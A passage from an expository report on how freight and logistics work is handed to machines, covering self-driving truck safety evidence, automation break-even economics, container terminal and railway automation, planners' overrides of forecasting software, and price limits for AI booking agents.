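Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety, and that developers would have to add other methods, including simulation. In a simulation, engineers can change a recorded drive so that a car cuts in half a second earlier or the road is wet. They can run dangerous scenes thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, including scenes that a truck might meet once in ten million miles. The results are only as accurate as the simulated sensors, tyres and drivers, and they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

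In shadow running, a person drives while the automated system works out what it would have done, and engineers look at the cases where the two disagreed. The situations are real and the software cannot hurt anyone, but other drivers respond to the person's actions, so nobody sees how they would have responded to the system's. When a safety driver takes over from the system, engineers can reconstruct the scene and estimate whether the truck would otherwise have crashed, but every such estimate depends on a simulation or a judgement.

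A safety case brings these pieces together in a structured argument. The main claim might be that a truck is acceptably safe between Dallas and Houston. Narrower claims support it, such as that the truck can stop safely if a brake circuit fails, and each has its own tests, calculations or driving data. A safety case can also support claims about events too rare to observe. Suppose a brake circuit and its separate backup each fail on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in 100 million, a rate no test fleet could confirm by driving.

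The two circuits may not be independent. If the same faulty software controls both, or one spilled fluid damages both, they may fail together far more often than independent circuits would. A safety case can also omit a hazard that nobody imagined. Aurora ran over four million tests before its January 2026 release, but that number means little without knowing what the tests covered and what counted as passing. Outsiders have little chance to check these details. Land Line reports that the Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, told federal regulators in 2026 that nobody had ever been allowed to experiment with such a revolutionary technology on so little information.

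Some of the missing evidence can come only from using the systems. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies as a step between testing and general release, with regulators reviewing the results and changing the rules as they learned. Freight companies that open one route at a time voluntarily do something similar, but the company usually decides whether its pilot has succeeded.

### The cost of waiting

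Demanding proof also does harm, because human drivers go on having fatal crashes in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It models hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopt the vehicles and how quickly the vehicles improve. In the long run, allowing them at 10% saved more lives in every future examined, and in some cases over half a million more.

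The reasoning is that a small safety gain adds up over many miles, and that vehicles improve faster once they are in use. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If vehicles that were 10% safer drove a tenth of those miles, about 330 fewer people would die each year.

Proving from deaths alone that a vehicle is 10% safer than human drivers takes about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, which would take Waymo more than 200 years at 4 million miles a week. A regulator who adopts the 10% rule therefore has to judge safety from simulation, minor crashes and safety cases. If that judgement is wrong and the vehicles are 10% worse, they would cause 330 extra deaths a year by the same arithmetic until somebody noticed, which would take a similarly long time. The case for acting early is much stronger when the apparent margin is large, as it is for Waymo in most of its cities,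 than when it is 10%.

For trucks, the argument applies mainly to how many a company runs and on which roads. An observer does not directly delay the safety benefit, because the system is already driving, but paying an observer on every trip makes it more expensive to put more trucks on the road.

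## Tasks and sites that are costly to automate

Even a self-driving truck that everyone accepts as safe can do only part of a driver's job. A driver also checks the tyres before leaving, deals with breakdowns and finds the right door at the back of a shop. Whether a company automates each of these tasks depends largely on how often it comes up and how much it varies.

### The break-even rule

Automating a task pays when the number of cases a year (V), times the saving on each case (s), is more than the yearly cost of automating it (C):

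V × s > C

The saving per unit, s, is what remains after paying for the machine's power, repairs and mistakes. The yearly cost, C, covers the equipment, spread over its life, and the work of setting it up. Dividing C by s gives the yearly break-even volume.

Suppose the warehouse that sells bottled water wants a robot arm to load goods onto pallets. The table uses invented costs.

| Goods | Cases a year | Saving per case | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of automating |
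|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard boxes | 1,000,000 | €0.40 | €400,000 | €150,000 for the arm |
| Packs of bottles | 100,000 | €0.40 | €40,000 | €30,000 for a second gripper |
| Christmas trees | 2,000 | €2.50 | €5,000 | €40,000 for a special gripper |

Automating the lifting of a tree saves about six times as much as automating the lifting of a box, because trees are slow to lift by hand. But the warehouse would need to handle 16,000 trees a year for the automation to break even, so people still lift them, even if engineers know how to automate the work.

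The rule assumes that the company can cut the hours it pays for. If somebody must be on shift for the trees anyway, a machine that takes over ten minutes of that person's other work may save nothing. Automating the last remaining task can save more than the rule implies. Suppose the warehouse keeps one person on the night shift, at €60,000 a year, only to handle 2,000 unusual items. At €2.50 per item, automating them would appear to save €5,000, but it would save €60,000 because the shift could close. A leftover task can therefore stay with people for years and then be automated suddenly.

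In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) found that each addition of data, training or model size improves the accuracy of image-recognition models less than the one before, so going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy. They applied these costs to 420 tasks that American workers do partly by eye. If each firm paid for its own system, automation would be worthwhile for about 11% of the wages spent on those tasks, and most of the saving would come from automating tasks in part. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest lasting arrangement and need not be a stage on the way to full automation.

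The result depends heavily on who pays for development. When one supplier serves every firm that has the same task, the share of work worth automating rises sharply, and the firms that adopt the system usually hand over most of the task. In highway driving, for example, few carriers could have paid for Aurora's four years of supervised driving, but Aurora can spread the cost over many carriers. A machine built to deliver to the back door of one particular restaurant has no similar market.

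### How small failure rates add up

A job usually has several steps, and a machine must complete all of them to finish without help. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing unaided is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. A company with 1,000 such jobs a day would need people to step in on about 96 of them. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, people would step in on about ten.

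A single unreliable step can limit how often a machine completes a job. If nine steps of a job each succeed 99.9% of the time and the tenth succeeds 90% of the time, the machine completes 89% of jobs. Making the nine reliable steps perfect would raise this only to 90%, while improving the weak step to 99% would raise it to 98%. A company therefore gains more from improving the weak step, or giving it to a person, than from refining the others.

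Failures often cluster. Fog might stop the same truck at several steps, or stop every truck on a route at once. For the same failure rate per step, clustering lets more jobs finish without human help, but it concentrates the need for help in a few hours. The company must have enough people for those hours or accept delays.

### Highways and last miles

Aurora's system does the common work of driving between distribution centres for McLane, a distributor that supplies chain restaurants, while McLane's drivers do the more varied work of delivering to the restaurants. Quartz reports that the two companies ran a supervised pilot for three years, covering 280,000 miles and 1,400 deliveries, before they agreed to start driverless runs.

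The last miles to a restaurant are harder to automate than the highway between Dallas and Houston. The highway is the same road on every trip, and at the pilot's peak the trucks went back and forth on it twice a day, whereas each restaurant has its own alley, door and delivery hours. Somebody also has to carry the food inside, so a truck that drove itself to the restaurant would still need a person aboard. Automating the driving would therefore save little money unless a machine could unload the truck or the restaurant's staff agreed to do it.

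Splitting a trip between human and automated driving adds cost because the trailer must change trucks or drivers at each end of the automated stretch. If each change costs $50 and automated driving saves 50 cents a mile, the automated stretch must exceed 200 miles to save money. Routes between two distribution centres, like McLane's, are natural places to start because the goods would stop at both ends anyway, so the split adds almost no cost.

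Other parts of the driver's job move to new people. An operator can station an inspector at each terminal to check every truck before it leaves. Breakdowns are harder to handle because nobody knows where they will happen. If a repair crew must be able to reach any truck within two hours at 60 miles an hour, each crew can cover 240 miles of road. Aurora's 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix would then need at least five crews, whether it carried five trucks or 500. With five trucks, the crews could easily cost more than the drivers did. This fixed cost favours adding trucks to a busy route over opening many routes with few trucks.

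### Help from a distance

Remote assistance also gets cheaper per truck as the fleet grows. The average number of busy assistants is the number of trucks on the road times the calls each makes per hour times the length of a call in hours. Suppose each truck needs six minutes of help once every ten hours. Two hundred trucks would then keep two assistants busy on average (200 × 0.1 × 0.1), while five trucks would keep one assistant busy only 5% of the time.

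The company needs more assistants than its average call load requires, because calls arrive unevenly. With one assistant for five trucks, roughly 5% of calls have to wait. With five assistants for 200 trucks, the standard queueing formula gives about 6%. The number of trucks per assistant rises from 5 to 40, although the software is no better. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of a capable system unless the operator also reports how often its trucks need help and how long they wait for it.

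This calculation fails when many trucks need help for the same reason. If a dust storm stopped all 200 trucks within an hour, their calls would take 20 hours of assistants' time, and the last truck would wait about four hours for one of the five assistants. That delay would be a nuisance for a Level 4 truck that had stopped somewhere safe, but dangerous for a system that needed an answer while moving. Such a system therefore needs far more assistants per vehicle, possibly one for each.

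### Picking in warehouses

Warehouse picking means taking ordered items from storage. Robots have long carried shelves to workers, but grasping a soft, shiny or tangled object is harder. Lavia (2025), in *The Future of Warehousing*, cites estimates that the accuracy of robotic arms rose from 60–70% in 2019 to 80–90%. An arm that picks each item correctly 65% of the time would complete 18% of four-item orders without help, compared with 52% at 85% accuracy and 96% at 99%. The published ranges mix different arms and tasks, and an arm can often try again after dropping something, so these percentages only illustrate how much the last few percentage points of accuracy matter.

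In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that picks items from fabric bins and puts new stock into them. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the types of item it stored and could call a person when it couldn't move something. If the items in each order were drawn at random from those types, Vulcan could pick every item in only about a third of four-item orders. But a warehouse can still benefit from the robot on the other orders if people pick the remaining items and the two sets are combined at the packing table.

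A robot is much easier to use if it recognises its failures. When it signals that it cannot grip a bag of dog food, a worker loses a minute. But if it sends shampoo in place of conditioner without noticing, the company pays for a return, and someone must decide whether the bottle can be resold. *AI's supporting role in supply chains* (Cottrill, 2025) includes returns among the tasks that still call for human judgement. It also describes work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who place most warehouses at an elementary stage, in which robots and people work together only on structured tasks.

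### The value of the work that remains

The tasks left to people can become more important as machines take over the others. This argument builds on Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which describes production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Task qualities are multiplied together in the model, so good work on one task is worth more when the others also go well.

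*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor as writing that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, it "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes one, the worker can do the others better. Suppose someone picks, checks and packs orders in a hurry and gets each task right 90% of the time. About 73% of orders leave correctly (0.9³). A machine then takes over picking, with only 85% accuracy. If the worker uses the freed time to check and pack with 99% accuracy, 83% of orders leave correctly, so the company gains even though the machine picks less accurately than the worker did.

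If the machine later reaches 99% accuracy as well, each percentage point of packing accuracy adds 0.98 points to the share of correct orders, compared with 0.81 points when the worker did everything in a hurry. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that adding up the tasks machines can do overstates how many workers they will displace.

It is less certain whether the worker gains. The company may use the freed time to employ fewer packers, leaving the rest as hurried as before. If many people can pack well, competition for the job will hold down the wage no matter how valuable packing has become. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a commentary from an American think tank, adds that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

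### When several steps go at once

The need to check an AI system's output can be a reason to hand over hard steps along with easy ones, and so to move faster than the reasoning so far suggests. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work done as a sequence of steps, where a person must check the system's output before using it. If the system does several steps in a row, one check at the end is enough. A longer chain is more likely to contain an error, but it saves the checks in between.

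Suppose a clerk books a carrier in three steps: reading the order, choosing the carrier and writing the booking. Each step takes the same time by hand, and all three take five minutes. An AI agent does them in seconds, but checking its work takes the clerk three minutes whether it has done one step or all three, and if the check finds a mistake the agent starts again. If the agent gets each step right 80% of the time, it gets all three right 51% of the time, so the clerk needs about two checks per booking. These take 5.9 minutes, which is longer than working by hand. If the agent's accuracy rises to 85%, the clerk's time falls to 4.9 minutes and the agent should do all three steps. At either accuracy, giving the agent only one or two of the steps would take the clerk longer than doing everything by hand.

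A small improvement can therefore lead a firm to automate a whole job at once. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, though in their model this is because workers shift their time between tasks. Both models suggest that companies don't always hand over one task at a time.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining data on which tasks people give to AI with data on the order in which workers do them. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than would happen by chance. Similar steps were also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps were. These findings fit the model, but showing that firms switched all at once would require following the same firms over time.

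Sudden handovers to AI are probably more likely in booking, invoicing and planning than on the road, because a person can catch an error in paperwork before it does harm. In physical work such as trucking, a check at the end of the job comes too late to prevent an accident.

### Why existing sites change in pieces

A company deciding whether to automate an existing site has already paid for its manual equipment. Suppose a new automated yard crane costs €300,000 a year, including its purchase, while a new manual one costs €350,000: €100,000 for the crane and €250,000 for its drivers. A company building a new site would choose the automated crane. A company that already owns a manual crane with no resale value would compare €300,000 with the €250,000 it pays the drivers, and keep the old crane until it wore out.

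The difference is larger if automating a new site offers little advantage. According to The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity*, building and running a container terminal for 30 years costs about the same whether it is manual or fully automated, because a manual terminal costs less to build but more to run.

Converting a terminal to automation also disrupts its work. A terminal that closes a third of its yard to install new cranes loses the income from that third, and its customers may move to another port and stay there. During the change, people and driverless vehicles share one site, and operators usually fence off the driverless area. Replacing manual cranes one by one as they wear out would put automated cranes among workers, so terminals tend to convert in large blocks.

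*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes two American operators that automated. One did so only because it had acquired undeveloped land next door, and it would probably not have converted its old terminals. The other spent ten years rebuilding its terminals into a single automated one and had to shut down for a time. The rebuild doubled its capacity, but the automated equipment broke down more often than conventional equipment.

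### Container terminals

A quay crane lifts a container off the ship, a vehicle carries it to the yard, a yard crane stacks it, and a truck or train takes it away through a gate. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022), in *Container Terminal Automation*, call a terminal fully automated if both the transport to the yard and the stacking are unmanned, and semi-automated if only the stacking is. A terminal can therefore count as fully automated even if people still operate its quay cranes. Of the 63 automated terminals they counted, 18 were fully automated.

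The table shows how some of them started.

| Terminal | Starting point | What the operator automated | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, Rotterdam | New in June 1993 | Vehicles and stacking from the opening | Quay cranes |
| Yang Shan phase 4 (Shanghai) and New Qianwan (Qingdao) | New | Vehicles and stacking | Quay cranes, by remote control |
| Antwerp Gateway | Working terminal | Stacking on a third of the site since 2006; the rest planned for 2022–2026 | Quay cranes, vehicles and the unconverted yard |
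| TraPac, Los Angeles | Working terminal with adjacent land | Vehicles and stacking on the added land, opened in 2016 | Quay cranes and the whole of the old area |
| Middle Harbor, Long Beach | Two working terminals with reclaimed land | Vehicles and stacking, opened in 2016 and completed in 2021 | Quay cranes |

The first automated port terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993. By the end of the century, the only other one was a semi-automated terminal in Singapore, and most of the rest came after 2012. *Why port automation fails*, by the port consultancy TBA Group, describes the spread of such terminals after Rotterdam's as a steep learning curve, with lower productivity than operators expected.

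Quay cranes have been the slowest part of a container terminal to automate. In 2021, 28 years after automation began at Rotterdam, no terminal had fully automated them, according to Hansa's *case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), which summarises the International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation*. They are harder to automate than yard equipment because a ship moves on the water and arrives with a different load each time. Some automated cranes still need a person to guide the container for the last few inches. Remote control moves the crane operator to an office without removing the job, and its effects on productivity have been mixed.

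Even at highly automated terminals, people handle the cases that machines cannot. Interviewees told GAO that automated equipment could not respond to exceptions and might need more maintenance, and that rain or fog could blind sensors when a person in the cab could still see. At some automated gates, a camera reads each truck's details and a clerk then checks them on a screen.

The Chinese terminals show what a company can do on empty land, but their operators also had unusual reasons for automating. Knatz and colleagues asked terminal operators in China and the United States to rate their reasons from 0 to 7. Showing or testing new technology scored 6.0 in China and 1.2 in the United States, and public subsidies scored 3.5 and 0.3. An operator with those reasons may automate a terminal that would not be profitable on its own, so these sites are weak evidence about what an ordinary freight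 company would choose.

Operators in the survey also tested the automated equipment at new terminals for between 2 and 37 months before full operations began. The operator with the shortest test had already automated another terminal. Testing before opening is safer than testing with customers' freight, but the terminal earns nothing until it opens, so the operator has a strong incentive to hurry.

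### Did the machines do better?

The International Transport Forum concluded that automated ports are generally not more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location and organisation matter more. King (2019) reports a McKinsey survey in which operators had expected automation to raise productivity by 10–35%, but saw it fall by 7–15%. Operating costs fell by 15–35%, less than the 25–55% they had hoped for. An executive told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals made a little over 20 moves an hour, compared with the high 30s at many conventional ones.

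Operators were more positive in the survey by Knatz and colleagues, reporting that most of the expected benefits had appeared. In a comparison prepared for American port employers, two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach handled nearly twice as many containers per paid dockworker hour as conventional terminals nearby. These results can all be true, because a terminal with fewer workers can move more containers per worker even if its cranes wait longer for each vehicle. The employers' figure also does not include the cost of the machines.

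Faster yards may not help if the rest of the supply chain is slow. According to S&P Global, one port representative and one terminal operator told GAO that any gain at a terminal would be lost unless trucking and warehouses sped up too. Some interviewees saw little use in opening terminals all night when the warehouses that receive the containers are shut.

Automated cargo equipment is slow to recover its cost, and how slow depends on volume. A few American ports and operators told GAO that it could take 10 to 20 years or more, nearly the life of the equipment. One interviewee put the minimum volume at 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year. That is too strict as a general rule, since 12 of the 63 automated terminals in Knatz and colleagues' list handle less than one million, but it explains why most ports have not automated their cranes. Steady volume may matter as much as size. Hansa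 reports that terminals with fluctuating traffic do better with less automation, because they can bring in extra dockworkers for a busy week but not extra cranes. Labour agreements also restrict what some American terminals may automate.

### AutoHaul

The mining company Rio Tinto automated an existing railway that carries iron ore from its mines in Western Australia to the coast. It approved the project, called AutoHaul, in 2012 and planned to finish by 2015. In early 2017 it began running trains in automatic mode with drivers still aboard. In July 2018 a train made the first driverless delivery, carrying about 28,000 tonnes of ore some 280 kilometres to port while staff monitored it from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. By the end of that year driverless trains were running across the network.

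Rio Tinto's driverless train project finished about three years late, even though the company had several advantages over a trucking company. It owned the mines, the tracks and the trains, and it repeated a small number of journeys with one kind of cargo. A driver's wage is tiny beside the value of 28,000 tonnes of ore, but the round trip lasts much longer than one shift, so driverless trains also removed the need to stop and change drivers.

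### Which cases are exceptions

Control did not pass gradually from people to machines at Rotterdam and the newer Chinese terminals. Their vehicles and yard cranes had no drivers when the terminals opened, and customers' freight never went through a long period in which people drove beside the machines. No dockworker handed over a job at those sites, because the jobs had never existed there.

The same terminals, though new, are automating their quay cranes gradually. People still load and unload the ships. Where they do this by remote control, their workplace has changed, but so far they still make the decisions. GAO found that terminals generally adopt automated gates first, cargo equipment later and more advanced planning software last.

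Antwerp and Los Angeles fit the gradual pattern well, with manual and automated areas working side by side for years. Long Beach is harder to classify. The operator took about a decade to replace two conventional terminals with one automated terminal and opened the new site in phases, but the change within each phase was abrupt.

Some handovers stopped or went backwards. Knatz and colleagues list terminals at Thamesport, near London, and in Copenhagen where operators cancelled their plans to automate. One American operator tried remote control of yard cranes but returned to conventional equipment after finding that the work was slower and the crane operators disliked it. Lists of automated terminals leave these cases out, which makes automation look more like a one-way process than it is.

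AutoHaul is the closest of these cases to a sudden handover of an existing job. Rio Tinto extended driverless running across its network less than six months after the first driverless train delivered its ore. But drivers had ridden on the automated trains for more than a year before that, so the handover still counts as gradual. The period with a person aboard was shorter because a single company owned the private track and the job was repetitive.

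## How planners come to accept or override algorithms

Forecasts and stock orders should be quicker to hand over to software than driving or crane work. Yet many companies still have a person review the software's proposals, and that person often changes them. The review is worthwhile only if those changes improve the forecasts and orders.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

One reason for overrides is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on when this preference arises. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done, using the same data, such as test scores and work experience.

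Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were. Others saw the model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for predictions about ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The model's predictions earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

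People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in their own predictions. The pattern was similar when people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so a manager deciding whether to trust a planner or the software may be averse to algorithms too. But participants seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own, which suggests that planners would be more reluctant than their managers to rely on the software.

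In these experiments, participants who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in the human predictions, so the findings do not show that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. But planners work with the same software every week and see its mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion under that condition.

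### A small right to change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. They asked 288 people to predict pupils' results on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

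The size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people used the model. In another experiment, 71% chose it when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 68% when the limit was 2, and 47% when they could change nothing. People allowed small changes also made better predictions on average than those allowed none, because more of them used the model. Letting people completely overrule any 10 of the 20 predictions made them just as willing to use the model, but in one experiment it did not improve accuracy. A company that wants planners to accept its software might therefore limit the size of their changes but not the number.

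In the bottled-water warehouse, a cap of 10% would let the planner raise the order from 420 cases to 462, but not to the 600 needed for the festival. The cap did no harm in the experiments because the model already had all the information that participants had. When a planner has information that the software lacks, such as news of a festival, a tight cap would block a necessary change.

The right to adjust an algorithm's output can win acceptance only from people who are free to refuse it. The study participants chose whether to use the model, whereas a manager can switch on automatic ordering without the planner's agreement. Planners' aversion to algorithms can slow a handover, but it is unlikely to stop one that their managers want.

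### Which changes improve a forecast

Planners change many of the forecasts that software gives them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could alter forecasts made by software. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

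An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives results by company. Planners at the three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts. Planners at the fourth company, a retailer that forecast weekly, changed 8% of forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table gives the median error as a percentage of actual sales.

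| Change to the forecast | Software's error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they were right about the direction no more than half the time, and they doubled the typical error. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error slightly but increased the average error from about 29% to 40%, because some of the new figures were far too high.

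Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism. Sales and marketing staff attend the meetings that settle the final forecast, and people who have planned a promotion tend to expect it to work. Planners probably want better evidence before lowering a forecast, because doing so goes against those hopes.

Poor software forecasts also led to some of the changes. At the retailer, planners would have done better to assume that next week's sales would equal this week's than to use the software's forecast. Rejecting a forecast from such a system can be sensible even if the planner's replacement is no better. Later work also suggests that the overall benefit of planners' changes is small. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and finds that changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products.

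### What people knew that the software did not

Some overrides correct what the software optimizes for rather than its demand forecasts. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) covers orders for 19,417 combinations of product and shop at five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved automatic orders from busy days to quieter ones to account for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the ordering system ignored. They also seem to have increased sales by keeping shelves better stocked.

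The researchers then built a rule that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the automatic orders in the same way. The rule spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. The managers had noticed a real defect, and the rule corrected it more consistently than they could.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a more direct test of overrides, which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran at a car parts retailer for 12 months with more than 30,000 products. Software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular shops, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of its suggestions. The researchers randomly chose shops in which to follow the buyers' decisions and ignored those decisions in the others. Shops that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

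The result reversed for parts new to the market, where the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. While cars are under warranty, their owners usually go to dealers for repairs, and dealers buy parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts wear out before the retailer has sold many of them. Buyers heard about these parts from their contacts at the manufacturers, while the software had little sales history for them.

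New parts are a small share of the total. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, covering 17,476 products handled by 24 buyers. Only 521 of the products were in their growth stage, according to the experiment's web appendix. If buyers reviewed only those, each would check about 22 products instead of about 730. Such a company could leave the other 97% of its products to the algorithm and still keep the overrides most likely to help.

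People also override instructions that are awkward to carry out. In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the packer had a better solution, and sometimes the prescribed packing was too hard or tiresome to follow exactly, so the packer took a larger box. According to a summary by Imdahl, about three quarters of the changes were to larger boxes, and the changes increased packing time by about half.

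Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and had the software prescribe a larger box for those from the start. Packers could still override the software. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new method. Among the packages the model picked out, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard.

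### Using overrides to decide what to hand over next

A company that records overrides can use them to decide its next step in the handover. To compare the software's forecast with the planner's, it needs only the two figures and the actual sales. If the software forecast 60 cases of water a day, the planner raised this to 80, and shops bought 62, the software was wrong by 2 cases and the planner by 18. The comparison fails when shelves run empty, because sales are then lower than what customers wanted to buy.

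A company should assess different kinds of override separately. Suppose that in one year a planner makes 200 small changes, each of which adds 2 cases to the error, and 20 large ones, each of which removes 50. Together the changes remove 600 cases of error, which makes the planner's work look well worth keeping, but the large changes alone would have removed 1,000. The company could let the software's forecast stand unless the planner wants a large change and can explain why.

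Written reasons for overriding a forecast matter because they separate changes based on specific information ("festival on Saturday") from hunches ("looked a bit low"). Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters for *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007) and recommend requiring written reasons, limiting adjustments, and checking afterwards whether the adjustments helped.

Evidence about forecasts accumulates much faster than evidence about crashes. A warehouse that makes weekly forecasts for 1,000 products can score 52,000 forecasts in a year. But that year may include only a handful of festivals, strikes and product launches, when a planner is most likely to have information the software lacks. A company can therefore have enough evidence to automate ordinary weeks long before it has enough to do without the planner.

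Stock orders, routes and carrier bookings are harder to score because nobody sees the result of the rejected choice. If a dispatcher turns down the cheapest carrier, the company never learns whether that carrier would have been late. If a bad choice would cost only money, the company can find out by ignoring a few of the dispatcher's overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did with its buyers' overrides.

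A low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that the software's proposals are good, because planners with automation bias may approve everything unread, including wrong proposals. The company can check by having someone work out a sample of decisions without seeing the software's answers and then comparing the two.

When software makes most decisions well, people may oversee many products and step in occasionally. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

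### Planners with more scenarios and more authority

Generative AI, which can write text and draw up plans, changes what planners have to judge. *Augmentation or overwhelm?* (Shurrab and Jonsson, 2026) compares job advertisements for planners at companies that had and had not adopted it, and draws on interviews with four senior managers. The interviewee from Amazon said planners there now make "million-dollar inventory decisions on their own" that used to need senior approval. An analysis that used to take six to eight hours now takes five minutes, and a planner who once compared three scenarios for a big event may now receive 300.

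This is one manager's account and does not show that the decisions improved. A planner who spent one minute on each of 300 scenarios would use up five hours, which is most of the time the system had saved. The planner will probably read only a few that the system ranks highly, so the system will have taken over much of the choice even though a person still makes the final decision.

Shurrab and Jonsson call the combination of wider authority and harder choices a paradox and warn that planners can end up checking AI output in addition to their old work. They recommend that companies automate the old tasks, filter the scenarios and define who may override what.

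### Agents that spend money

An AI agent that negotiates or books by itself has more control, because it can commit the company's money. Walmart uses Pactum AI agents to negotiate with its smaller suppliers, but Trumpler and colleagues do not report any price limits, the share of deals that go to a person, or an independent measure of savings. The case shows that a large company will delegate small purchases, but not how much discretion the agents have.

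Small purchases are a natural place to start using AI agents to negotiate. Suppose a buyer costs €50 an hour and needs four hours to negotiate a €5,000 contract. A 3% saving would be worth €150, less than the €200 cost of the buyer's time, so the company would normally accept the supplier's price. An agent that costs a few euros per negotiation makes bargaining worthwhile. Much of its work would be negotiating that nobody did before, so its use would be weak evidence that the company trusts it to replace a buyer on large contracts.

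Limits matter more in freight brokerage, where a broker finds a truck for a customer's load and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges. Suppose the customer pays $2,000 and trucks on that route usually cost about $1,600. The broker might let an AI agent book any approved carrier for between $1,400 and $1,700, and send everything else to a person.

The lower price limit matters as much as the upper one, because an offer of $600 may come from a carrier that has misread the load or from a thief. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes pricing software that raised the price of a textbook to $23 million, and another case in which thousands of products went on sale for a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000.

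A broker who limits the price of each booking also needs a daily limit or an alarm when average prices drift. Otherwise, an agent that overpays by $100 on each of 500 loads can lose $50,000 in a day without breaking its rule. To widen the limits safely, the broker can look at the bookings just outside them. If staff approve nearly all offers between $1,700 and $1,750, and those trucks arrive on time, the broker can raise the upper limit to $1,750. The broker should first check that staff are reading the offers.

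### Measuring an agent's autonomy

Trumpler and colleagues offer a way to see whether an agent's independence is growing. They distinguish delegation, in which someone gives the agent a task to complete within limits, from consultation, in which the agent asks for information or approval before it continues. In collaboration, the agent and someone else work on the task together. They put only delegation and consultation into their score:

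autonomy = w₁ × (share of tasks the agent created itself) + w₂ × (1 − share of tasks on which it consulted someone)

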